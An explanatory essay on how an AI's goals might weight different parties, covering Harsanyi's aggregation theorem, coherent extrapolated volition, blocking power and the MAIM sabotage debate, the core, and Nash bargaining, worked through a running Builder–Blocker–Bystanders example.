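# Bargaining power and contribution as grounds for weighting in AI value aggregation

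## What it means to weight parties in an AI's goals

Value aggregation combines several parties' preferences or values into one objective or policy for an artificial intelligence (AI). The parties may be people, companies or states. Some may have paid for the system or worked on it, while others may only be affected by it. When their wishes conflict, the system must favour some over others, so somebody has to decide how much weight each party gets. One option is to weight everyone equally. Other options give more weight to parties that could obstruct the project, helped to build it, or would do well without any agreement.

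In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch (2017) considers two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI together, and a couple whose domestic robot receives conflicting commands. In both cases, each party could instead get its own machine. For the nations, that could mean an arms race, which would leave less time to make either system safe. Critch argues that unless the terms attract both sides, nobody builds the joint system, and the question of whose values it should serve is moot. Much of the case for unequal weights starts from this need to attract both sides.

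### Utility and the weighted sum

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the party likes better. In the standard theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the numbers also reflect attitudes to risk. A party ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose Alice's utility is 0 for no cake and 30 for a whole cake. If she is indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-in-three chance of a whole one, her utility for half a cake must be 20.

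An outcome is Pareto optimal if no party can gain without another party losing. This criterion rules out little besides waste. Maximizing one party's utility and ignoring the other's is also Pareto optimal, as Critch notes, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to such a policy.

To choose among the Pareto optimal policies, one can have the AI maximize a weighted sum,

w1U1 + w2U2,

where U1 and U2 are the two parties' utilities and w1 and w2 are their weights, which are never negative and by convention add up to 1. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the sum of the parties' expected utilities under some such pair of weights. (If one weight is zero, ties have to go the neglected party's way.) The reasoning is geometric. Plot every pair of expected utilities that the AI could deliver. Because the AI can also pick between policies at random, the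 region has no dents, and a straight line can rest against any point on its outer edge. The slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights. The result carries over to more than two parties.

When two parties disagree about the facts, an agreement that fixes their weights permanently can leave both worse off by their own estimates. In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure they will show green. Both would rather have the robot give the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green than split it, since each then expects 27 instead of 20. A robot that applies the same weights whatever it sees cannot carry out this bet. With equal weights, for instance, it would always halve the cake. To carry out the bet, the robot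 must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot later observes, so the weights stay constant only when the parties agree about the facts. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red tint gives Alice nine times Bob's weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem and what it leaves open

The best-known argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed population, with three conditions on the ranking of lotteries over outcomes:

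1. The overall ranking, from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the ranking for each individual.
3. If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for every individual, A is at least as good overall; if A is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

Given these conditions, adding up the individuals' expected utilities reproduces the overall ranking, on some suitable choice of scale for each individual.

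In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong forum post, AlexMennen (2013) treated the theorem's overall ranking as an AI's preferences and concluded that the theorem constrains how the AI should be designed. (CEV is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for what a very advanced AI should aim at.) An AI that maximizes anything other than a weighted sum of people's utilities can choose an option that everyone likes less than some alternative. AlexMennen therefore argued against adding a separate term for equality, because individual utilities already include aversion to risk and the extra term could lead the AI to make a choice that humanity unanimously rejects.

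A commenter on the post objected to the first condition with an example. One agent cares only that 90% of the universe becomes paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. Without an AI they fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. Both would prefer a fair coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance, but choosing either result for certain leaves one of them with nothing. An AI that must leave neither agent worse off than the fight would therefore have to prefer the toss to both certain results. No expected-utility maximizer can do that, since the value of a toss never exceeds the value of its better result. One reply was to toss the coin first and then build whichever AI it picks. That gives each agent a 50% chance, but the objection still stands because the coin, not the AI's weighted sum, protects each agent.

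The three conditions do not determine how large the weights should be. A sum that counts one person a thousand times as heavily as another satisfies them, as does an equally weighted sum. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's conditions support weighted utilitarianism at most, and that theorems deriving equal weights need a further axiom of anonymity, which makes people's identities irrelevant.

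The weights also have no meaning until someone fixes the utility scales. Expected utility theory leaves the zero and unit of a person's utility function arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Alice's values of 0, 20 and 30 could equally be 0, 200 and 300. Multiplying her utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the AI's choices unchanged. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* traces this objection to Amartya Sen, John Broome and John Weymark. The paper shows how to avoid it for some rules outside expected utility theory, such as one that judges each option by whichever of several sets of weights gives it the lowest score, but the objection still applies to the plain weighted sum.

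In the discussion under AlexMennen's post, some readers worried about "utility monsters", beings that get far more utility out of resources than anyone else and so would receive all of them. One answer was to multiply the monster's utility by a small coefficient. That works, but the arithmetic is the same whether the coefficient corrects an inflated scale or discounts a being whose gains really are enormous. So a claim that two parties have equal weight is meaningless without a rule for comparing their utilities, such as setting each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1, and the choice of rule largely determines the weights.

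### Why a weight is not a share

A party's share of the benefits can differ from its weight. In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob now agree about the facts. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, halving the cake gives the highest weighted sum, so she gets half the cake at a weight of 0.6. The robot gives her the whole cake once her weight is above two thirds, for example at 0.7.

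The jump is more abrupt when each party's utility equals the amount it receives. If two parties are dividing a sum of money, the one with a weight of 0.51 gets all of it, and at equal weights every division scores the same. In Critch's terms, the weights select a face of the Pareto frontier (the set of Pareto optimal outcomes), and if that face is flat, something else has to select the point on it. Some points on the face may give a party less than its fallback, which is what it can expect if the parties reach no agreement. Two parties who want a 60–40 division cannot get it by using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in this objective. They have to specify the division itself or choose an objective that responds to shares.

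### Coherent extrapolated volition, votes and vetoes

All of this takes for granted a list of parties and a record of what each one wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an answer on both counts. The AI should do what people would agree in wanting "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". His simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Handing over box A grants the request and fails Fred. An AI following CEV would extrapolate in this way for all of humankind, including how people's views would develop in one another's company, and would act where the results converge. Nearly everyone, thus extrapolated, might want not to end up as raw material for paperclips. On pizza toppings they might never agree, and there the AI should leave people alone. (LessWrong's *Coherent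 Extrapolated Volition*, the forum's reference entry, records a looser use of the term for the idealized wishes of a single person.)

The open parameter is the extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose wishes the process takes as input. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, settles on all humans now alive, weighted equally. It also considers limiting the base to the project's contributors, or extending it to all mammals, the dead, or every sapient being anywhere. Leaving someone out of the base gives their wishes zero weight, except to the extent that people in the base care about them.

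Arbital gives mixed reasons for limiting the base to living humans. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes because it would be wrong to ignore powerless people who will have to live in the resulting future. It excludes other mammals partly because they don't sponsor the project and wouldn't get angry at being passed over. This reason is about power, and applying it to the children and the tribes would exclude them too, or make their inclusion depend on relatives who might take offence on their behalf. The ability to make trouble therefore already affects the choice of base, before anyone assigns weights within it.

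CEV also helps distinguish weights from votes. A vote records only which side each person is on, while a weighted sum also reflects how much they care. Suppose a policy would give sixty people 1 unit of utility each and take 7 units from each of ten others. The policy wins a vote by 60 to 10 but loses the equally weighted sum by 70 to 60. Yudkowsky had much the same contrast in mind when he wrote that a strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Equal votes and equal weights are different kinds of equality, and a small minority with a lot at stake will usually prefer equal weights.

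A veto differs from a weight because its holder can stop an outcome but cannot shape it. Yudkowsky held that the programmers of such an AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else and must not adjust its conclusions to their own taste, but may refuse to go ahead at any point before the final launch: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The later Arbital account gives the project's contributors a collective check. Those who contribute more have more influence over the check but no extra weight in the goal, because the check can only pass or reject what the equal-weight process produces. In practice, a veto can easily become a way to shape the goal, since anyone with a credible veto can offer not to use it in return for better terms.

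### Grounds for unequal weight, and a running example

One ground for giving a party more weight is blocking power, which is the ability to stop, delay or spoil a project, or to withhold something it needs. On one view, a party with this power should count for more because the project depends on its consent. A second ground is contribution, on the view that those who help create a benefit have a claim to more of it. The Shapley value measures a party's contribution by averaging what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. A third ground is a party's fallback, meaning how well it could do alone. A party with a good fallback has reason to insist on more from a joint project, and the Nash bargaining solution accounts for this by maximizing the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Impartial weighting, by contrast, ignores a party's power and contribution and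 usually counts each person equally, on the view that neither power nor contribution makes anyone's interests matter more.

We can compare them with a small numerical example. A joint AI project yields 100 units of benefit, which three parties with a combined population of 100 million can divide however they like.

| Party | People | What it could secure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 1 million | 40 units |
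| Blocker | 9 million | 10 units |
| Bystanders | 90 million | 0 units |

Builder and Blocker together can secure all 100 units. Adding Bystanders to any group adds nothing.

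## The ability to obstruct a project as a ground for weight

In the running example, Blocker could secure only 10 units alone, but Builder needs Blocker to get from 40 units to 100. Blocker's cooperation is therefore worth 60 units to Builder, six times what Blocker could secure alone. Parties can use such blocking power in at least four ways.

### Four ways to obstruct a project

The mildest way to obstruct a project is to refuse to join it. This hurts the project only if the party's membership is worth something, for instance because a joint project would have no rival to race against. The obstruction needn't be deliberate. Critch points out that when bargaining over an AI's policy is difficult or complicated, the parties are more likely to give up and go their separate ways.

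A party can also withhold an input, such as chips, skilled staff or a permit. The harder the input is to replace, the more this hurts the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats Taiwan's chip production as a chokepoint. It also discusses workers, who have long had power because they can withhold their labour. Automation would erode that power, and the paper suggests keys to computing power as a possible substitute.

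Building a rival system shrinks the original project's lead, which leaves less time for safety work, though the project can continue. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and they think it could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one. A rival system also gives its owner a better fallback if negotiations fail, so it can support a claim to weight based on both the ability to obstruct and the strength of that fallback.

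Finally, a party can sabotage the project. Unlike a chip supplier, whose power comes from having something the project needs, a saboteur may have nothing to offer except to stop doing damage.

### Sabotage between states

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to sabotage rivals' attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would also endanger them, so rivals have reason to stop the project early. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state would begin with espionage and covert interference, and could escalate to cyberattacks and eventually to strikes on data centres.

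The threatening state would mostly ask for restraint and inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat gives states "leverage to demand transparency measures". They mention "negotiated benefit-sharing" in their conclusion, but they don't argue that a state able to sabotage an AI should have a say in what the AI values. The power they describe is closer to a veto than a weight, though a state could try to trade it for a change in the AI's goals.

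The defence of sabotage has the same limit. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. That could justify stopping a rival's bid for supremacy. It would do much less to justify threatening a project that already served everyone to get a bigger share.

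### The participation argument

The case for turning blocking power into weight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The project needs certain parties to join, or at least to stand aside.
2. They will do so only if they expect to gain compared with having no agreement.
3. Conflict over the project would be worse for everyone than an agreement.
4. So an agreement must give those parties enough influence over the AI's goals.

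The argument is about what it takes to get a joint project at all, not whether powerful parties deserve more. This makes it attractive to people who can't agree on ethics, but it also means the argument depends on facts about which parties can block which projects.

Researchers disagree about whether a project needs the cooperation of states that could sabotage it. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that most of the conditions supporting the latter are missing. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Data centres can be rebuilt and training can move elsewhere. The attacker also risks retaliation, since the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*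 (AI Frontiers, 2025) also argues that states will find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM assumes.

*Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In a small sample of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other and both carried on more slowly, which fits the other evidence. *Refining MAIM* also argues that the plan to use sabotage as leverage for inspections is circular. A state needs inspections to know when its rival has crossed the line, yet it is supposed to obtain them by threatening to act when the rival crosses it. It could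 threaten other targets instead, but states have reason to resist such blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the limit by taking down its power grid. They add that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and effort away from research. This is a fair reply to the claim that sabotage is useless, because a threat that can't stop a project can still make it slower and more expensive, and the leader might concede something to avoid that.

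Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but on those odds China's objection would matter a good deal, although the project wouldn't strictly need China's consent.

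The leader can also try to avert an attack without making concessions. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack into three kinds: making it likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and offering reassurance and rewards such as technology-sharing. Only the third gives the potential attacker anything. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends combining promises of mutual restraint with hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient.

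Such measures would reduce what a blocker can ask for. Suppose the 40 units Builder would get from a solo project already account for the damage Blocker would do to it. If better defences raised that figure to 70, Blocker's cooperation would be worth 30 units to Builder instead of 60, even though nobody's needs or rights had changed. A weight based on blocking power therefore depends on when the parties negotiate, and both sides have reason to spend money on changing that power before they do.

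It is reasonable to assume that most companies and states will join the project only if they gain from it, but a party has to recognise a gain before it can act on it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. A government that doubts the technology may neither obstruct the project nor ask for a share. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a leader might also recognise a good settlement but turn it down because voters would see it as giving in to blackmail.

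The participation argument gives weight to whoever controls the means of obstruction, which may be a government, a board of directors or a few engineers. It doesn't require them to pass any gains on to the people they speak for. Delaney, for example, counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country stops being a great power. A deal that secured the Party's position might therefore be enough to prevent sabotage, whatever it did for the rest of the population.

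**Would conflict be worse for everyone?** The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a game-theoretic paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who conclude that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They say it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and undermines liberal democracy. If they are right, even the likely winner should prefer a deal.

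Others are more open to the possibility that a leader would prefer to race. In Delaney's analysis, the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make the AI safe with and without extra time, and how much worse a shared future would be than one the leader dominates. A government that expected safety to be easy and disliked its rival's values enough could rationally choose to race. Wildeford and Delaney also note that the United States may not want to give up a chance at dominance.

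James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability, so even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, war would remain ruinous for both sides, as the premise requires. But a nuclear state could also survive being left out of the project, so it would have less reason to risk war by attacking.

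Even if conflict is worse for everyone, that only tells the parties to agree on something. Blocker gets 10 units without an agreement, so it does better with 11 and also with 59. In fact, the more Blocker stands to lose from a conflict, the less Builder has to offer to avoid one. The premise can't show that a powerful party must receive a large share, and if conflict would hurt that party badly, it points towards a smaller one. (Whether a party can profit by making conflict look worse for others is a separate problem.)

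### From a gain to a say in the AI's goals

The conclusion is about influence over the AI's goals, but the premises show at most that certain parties must gain something. Money, access to the technology or a security guarantee could satisfy an investor or a state without changing those goals. MIRI suggests combining threats with inducements and credible assurances that the benefits will be shared.

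Delaney mentions one assurance that would involve the AI's goals. The United States could write into the specifications for its models that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block attempts to build an AI without this safeguard. This would protect China against one very bad outcome but give its preferences no weight in anything else. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much. Any such promise also might not hold once one side was dominant.

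The best argument that compensation won't always be enough comes from a comment on Arbital's CEV page. The page defends equal weights partly as a way for people to cooperate instead of fighting over the AI. The commenter replied that if avoiding conflict is the aim, the natural approach is to give each individual enough influence to remove the incentive to defect. Equal weighting instead greatly reduces the influence of many people, "including almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", whose cooperation the project needs.

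The commenter also considered the reply that superintelligence will create so much wealth that nobody will care about their exact share. That may be true of people who just want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and their wishes compete for resources however large the total becomes. For example, an investor who wants the galaxies filled with a particular kind of civilisation may not accept one vote in eight billion, even if guaranteed a comfortable retirement.

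How much this counts against equal weighting depends on how many of the people a project needs are like the second investor. The comment gives no evidence on that, and someone can help build an AI because they think equal treatment is right. A reply to the comment pointed to sections added to the page, including one on what to do if most of humanity turned out to be "selfish bastards". The contributors' collective check comes from that section and addresses the fear that the outcome will be horrible. The check does little for a contributor who merely wants more influence, because under the proposal the AI would ignore any strategic preference for the fallback and consider only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

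### Who can object to being left out

The same concern with cooperation helps determine who is included in CEV's extrapolation base. Arbital first gives two other reasons for leaving out nonhuman mammals. People could be wrong that animals' wishes should count, and including those wishes would then make the error permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. If people would conclude on reflection that animals matter, people's own extrapolated wishes will protect animals.

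Yudkowsky concedes that a project's contributors could use both reasons to justify extrapolating only themselves, since they too might be wrong to include everyone else, and other people's extrapolated wishes might also contain something dreadful. To separate animals from the people outside the project, he falls back on animals' lack of political power. Animals neither sponsor the project nor let it pass, so they fall outside the Schelling point, the arrangement that people can settle on without negotiation because it stands out. He excludes sapient beings elsewhere in the universe partly because they "aren't here to protest and withdraw political support". He uses the physicist Leo Szilard as an example of the dead, and says that Szilard won't rise from the grave and rebuke anyone.

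Giving weight to those who can obstruct a project is a sensible way to avoid a fight among living people. It is a poor account of whose interests matter, because an animal's pain doesn't depend on its ability to withdraw political support. The page allows for human advocates to protect animals, which means that animals, like others without blocking power, depend on somebody who has it. If a minority strongly wants to protect animals and most people hardly care, the minority may well prevail, but it has to use up some of its own influence to do so.

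The commenter doubted that "everyone now alive" stands out as clearly as the page assumes. Others could propose every creature whose wishes can be extrapolated, every human who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations. A rich person could propose weights based on current influence, which is the only one of these proposals that would track the power to obstruct the project.

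### Floors, coalitions and the core

The running example shows that the participation argument leaves much of the division open. Suppose first that each party can only accept a proposal or walk away alone. Builder will accept no less than 40 of the 100 units, Blocker no less than 10 and Bystanders no less than 0. These minimums add up to 50, so half of the total remains to be divided. An equal division per person would give Builder 1, Blocker 9 and Bystanders 90. Builder and Blocker would both refuse, which illustrates the Arbital commenter's point. But a division of 40, 10 and 50 meets every minimum and still gives Bystanders half of the total.

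Parties can also walk away together. A division is in the *core* if no group, whether one party or several, could secure more for its members by leaving and acting on its own. Write B, K and Y for the amounts that go to Builder, Blocker and Bystanders. The core then requires

B ≥ 40, K ≥ 10, Y ≥ 0, B + K ≥ 100 and B + K + Y = 100.

The requirement that B + K be at least 100 comes from the fact that Builder and Blocker can secure all 100 units without Bystanders. Since the three amounts add up to 100, Y must be zero. (The other two pairs add no further restriction, because Bystanders bring nothing to either.)

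| Builder, Blocker, Bystanders | Does it meet the individual floors? | Is it in the core? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 90 | No | No |
| 40, 10, 50 | Yes | No |
| 60, 30, 10 | Yes | No |
| 65, 35, 0 | Yes | Yes |

If Builder gets 60, Blocker 30 and Bystanders 10, Builder and Blocker can leave, secure 100 together and split the extra 10 equally, ending up with 65 and 35. Bystanders have nothing to offer either of them to come back. The same thing happens to any proposal that gives Bystanders anything. Builder can end up with anything from 40 to 90, and Blocker with the remaining 10 to 60. Where they settle in that range is a question for bargaining theory.

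So the participation argument guarantees a minimum share only to those strong enough to obstruct the project. In the example, 90 million of the 100 million people could receive nothing without making the agreement any less stable. The debate over sabotage already treats weaker parties in a somewhat similar way. Delaney's comparison of possible outcomes describes the peaceful one as "a future shared between the US and China" and doesn't separately count the value of that future to other countries.

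The result assumes that Builder and Blocker care only about their own units. If Blocker cared about Bystanders, it could give them part of its share, much as advocates for animals could use their influence within CEV on animals' behalf. The result also assumes that the two can do without Bystanders. Somebody could change that, possibly with the compute keys that Hendrycks and colleagues discuss. Suppose the joint project could not run unless Bystanders used their keys, and that without them Builder and Blocker could secure only their separate 40 and 10. The core would then include divisions that give Bystanders anything from zero to 50 units, because being needed raises the most they can bargain for but leaves their fallback at zero.

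## Fallbacks and the Nash bargaining solution

In the running example, Builder and Blocker can settle on any division that gives Builder between 40 and 90 of the 100 units. The best-known rule for choosing one of these divisions comes from the mathematician John Nash. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who could collaborate for mutual benefit in several ways, and works out how much each should expect to get. The answer depends on their fallbacks, so the theory makes precise the idea that a party with a good fallback should count for more.

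### Nash's problem and axioms

Nash assumes that the two people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumes that neither can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. This last assumption suits two people bartering goods better than two states that could sabotage each other's data centres, since sabotage can worsen the other side's fallback.

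As with the weighted sum, we can plot every pair of expected utilities that the parties could reach. Nash adds the disagreement point, which marks their two fallbacks. A rule for choosing an outcome should then meet four conditions, here in the modern form that Anbarci and Sun (2012) give in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*:

1. Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another would be better for both parties.
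2. Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
3. Symmetry: if the fallbacks are equal and swapping the parties leaves the plot unchanged, both get the same utility.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule didn't pick doesn't change the outcome, provided the fallbacks stay the same.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It picks the outcome that maximizes

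(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

where u1 and u2 are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d1 and d2 are their fallbacks. With more parties, the product has one factor for each.

The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains. Scale invariance lets us choose utility scales on which each party gains 1 there. Every other available pair of gains must then add up to 2 or less, because mixing a little of a pair with a larger sum into the first outcome would push the product above 1. If extra options expanded the available set to a large square that treats the parties alike and has one side along the line where the gains add up to 2, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require gains of 1 each. By the fourth condition, removing the extra options leaves that choice unchanged.

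### Equal treatment and unequal results

Nash writes that the symmetry condition expresses "equality of bargaining skill". The results can still be unequal, because the parties can differ in their fallbacks and in what they could gain. When Builder and Blocker divide the 100 units between themselves, the rule maximizes (B − 40)(K − 10) with B + K = 100. Their fallbacks account for 50 units, and the product is largest when they split the other 50 equally. Each gains 25 units, so Builder gets 65 and Blocker gets 35.

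The economist Rasmusen offers an intuition for the equal split with a model in which each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher makes the talks more likely to fail. The side with the bigger share loses more if the talks fail, so it has less reason to be tough.

The Nash solution can give the parties unequal gains when they can't transfer value directly to each other. In Nash's own example, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, while Bill keeps his box and Jack keeps his hat. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, though the two numbers can't be compared because each scale is arbitrary. If the values were sums of money and the two could pay each other, Bill would also keep the ball, the total gain would rise to 18, and each would get 9. So side payments can change how the gains are divided, as well as make an agreement easier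 to reach.

The Nash solution also depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. In an example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), two agents with fallbacks of zero divide a pie. One is risk-neutral, and the other is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral agent two thirds. The risk-averse agent gets less because even a small piece is worth a lot to it, so it has more to fear from a breakdown. Similarly, if one country fears a failed negotiation over AI more than another does, it will tend to get a worse settlement, however reasonable its fear is.

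The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from different axioms. As Baumann (2022) explains in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, it replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity requirement, which roughly means that a party shouldn't lose when its opportunities improve. Each party gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. (The philosopher David Gauthier later built a theory of justice on a closely related rule.)

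In the running example, both rules give 65 and 35. Suppose a law forbids Blocker from receiving more than 35 units. The Nash division stays the same because it already complies. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Blocker's largest possible gain falls from 50 to 25 while Builder's stays at 50, so Builder should gain twice as much as Blocker. The division moves to about 73.3 and 26.7. Blocker would therefore lose more than 8 units because of a cap that the original division already satisfied.

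Both rules also require deciding what counts as a fallback. The 65–35 division measures gains from Builder's 40 units. But Builder may be able to get those units only by ending the talks for good, and neither side gets anything while the talks continue. If Blocker then offers 50, Builder's threat to leave is hard to believe, since Builder would get 10 fewer units by leaving. On this reasoning, the two divide the 100 units equally. If Builder could get 70 alone, Blocker would have to offer 70. Under this approach, a fallback guarantees its owner a minimum but increases the owner's share only if it is worth more than an equal split.

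### Who gets a seat

The division also depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose that a law or a technical lock stops Builder and Blocker from going ahead without Bystanders' consent. The fallbacks are still 40, 10 and 0, and the three parties split the remaining 50 units equally. If Bystanders then divide into two parties, each with its own veto and a fallback of zero, the 50 units are split equally among four parties instead of three.

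| Who must consent | Builder | Blocker | Bystanders in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder and Blocker | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| All three | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| All three, with Bystanders as two parties | 52.5 | 22.5 | 25 (12.5 each) |
| Every person separately | 40.5 | 14.5 | 45 |

The last row assumes that each person's fallback is an equal share of their group's. Every person then gains the same amount, but Builder's 1 million people still get 40.5 units in total because they keep their fallback under the rule.

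Everyone's needs, numbers and fallbacks are the same in every row. Bystanders go from nothing to 45 units solely because the list of parties who must consent changes. Choosing those parties therefore matters at least as much as any later argument about weights, and the Nash axioms don't help with that choice because they apply only once the list is fixed.

Parties therefore have a reason to resist being counted together. Suppose all three must consent, but Builder and Blocker merge into one party with a fallback of 50. The merged party and Bystanders split the surplus of 50 units equally, so the merged party gets 75. Separately, Builder and Blocker would have got about 83.3 between them. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*, derive this result from a version of the Nash solution in which coalitions can bargain. Forming a coalition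 leaves its members worse off when agreement must be unanimous, but it can benefit them in other settings. For example, if Builder and Blocker could secure all 100 units by leaving together, merging would give them a fallback of 100 and Bystanders would get nothing.

### Bargaining power as an exponent

Dropping the symmetry condition allows for differences in bargaining power beyond those in the fallbacks. The rule then maximizes

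(u1 − d1)^b1 × (u2 − d2)^b2,

where b1 and b2 are positive numbers that stand for the parties' bargaining power. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this asymmetric solution in 1972. When the parties divide a fixed total that each values in proportion to the amount, the exponents give the split of the surplus directly. If Builder's exponent is 0.8 and Blocker's is 0.2, Builder takes 40 of the 50 surplus units and ends up with 80, leaving Blocker with 20.

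Giving Bystanders an exponent of 2 has the same effect on the division as counting them as two parties, and giving each group an exponent equal to its population reproduces the last row of the table. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, drew this connection between unequal exponents and replicated bargainers. A negotiator who loses an argument about exponents might therefore argue instead about how many parties each group counts as.

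In practice, the exponents can depend on how patient each party is. If parties take turns making offers and each refusal causes a delay, the party that minds delay more will accept less. Anbarci and Sun cite a 1986 result that, as the time between offers shrinks, the outcome approaches an asymmetric Nash solution whose exponents depend on how strongly each side discounts the future. The exponents are equal if the parties are equally patient. In other models they survey, each party's exponent is its chance of making the next proposal.

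Anbarci and Sun also interpret an exponent as a party's chance of winning a lottery in which the winner dictates the terms but must leave the loser its fallback. If Builder wins, the division is 90–10, and if Blocker wins, it is 40–60. Builder's expected share is 65 at even odds and 80 with a four-in-five chance of winning, which matches the two divisions above. They show that the only rule that does at least as well for everyone as the lottery with given odds, and also ignores irrelevant alternatives, is the Nash solution with those odds as exponents.

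Being patient or controlling the agenda doesn't give a party a better claim on the AI's goals. A company that is running out of money may have to settle quickly while a government can wait, but that doesn't make the company's interests less important. Even if an exponent can describe how a negotiation is likely to turn out, recommending it as a fair weight requires a further argument.

### The weights implied by the solution

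Every Pareto optimal outcome maximizes some weighted sum of utilities, so we can work out which weights the Nash solution corresponds to. The product is largest where its logarithm is largest, and that logarithm is

ln(u1 − d1) + ln(u2 − d2).

If a small move along the Pareto frontier changes the utilities by Δu1 and Δu2, the logarithm changes by roughly Δu1/(u1 − d1) + Δu2/(u2 − d2). At the solution no small move can make this positive. The same condition identifies the maximum of a weighted sum in which

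w_i is proportional to 1/(u_i − d_i).

In words, a party's implied weight is inversely proportional to its gain. With unequal exponents, the weight is proportional to b_i/(u_i − d_i).

Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, traces the idea to Lloyd Shapley in 1969. Shapley wanted an outcome that was efficient and equitable under the same weights, meaning that it maximizes the weighted sum and makes the weighted gains equal. With strictly convex options, the symmetric Nash solution is the only outcome that does both.

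The weights adjust to the utility scales. If a party's utilities all become ten times as large, its gain does too, and its implied weight falls to a tenth of what it was. Nash bargaining therefore avoids the problem of arbitrary scales in a plain weighted sum, and a utility monster can't claim more merely because its numbers are bigger. However, because the rule never compares gains between parties, it can't account for cases where one party really does have far more at stake.

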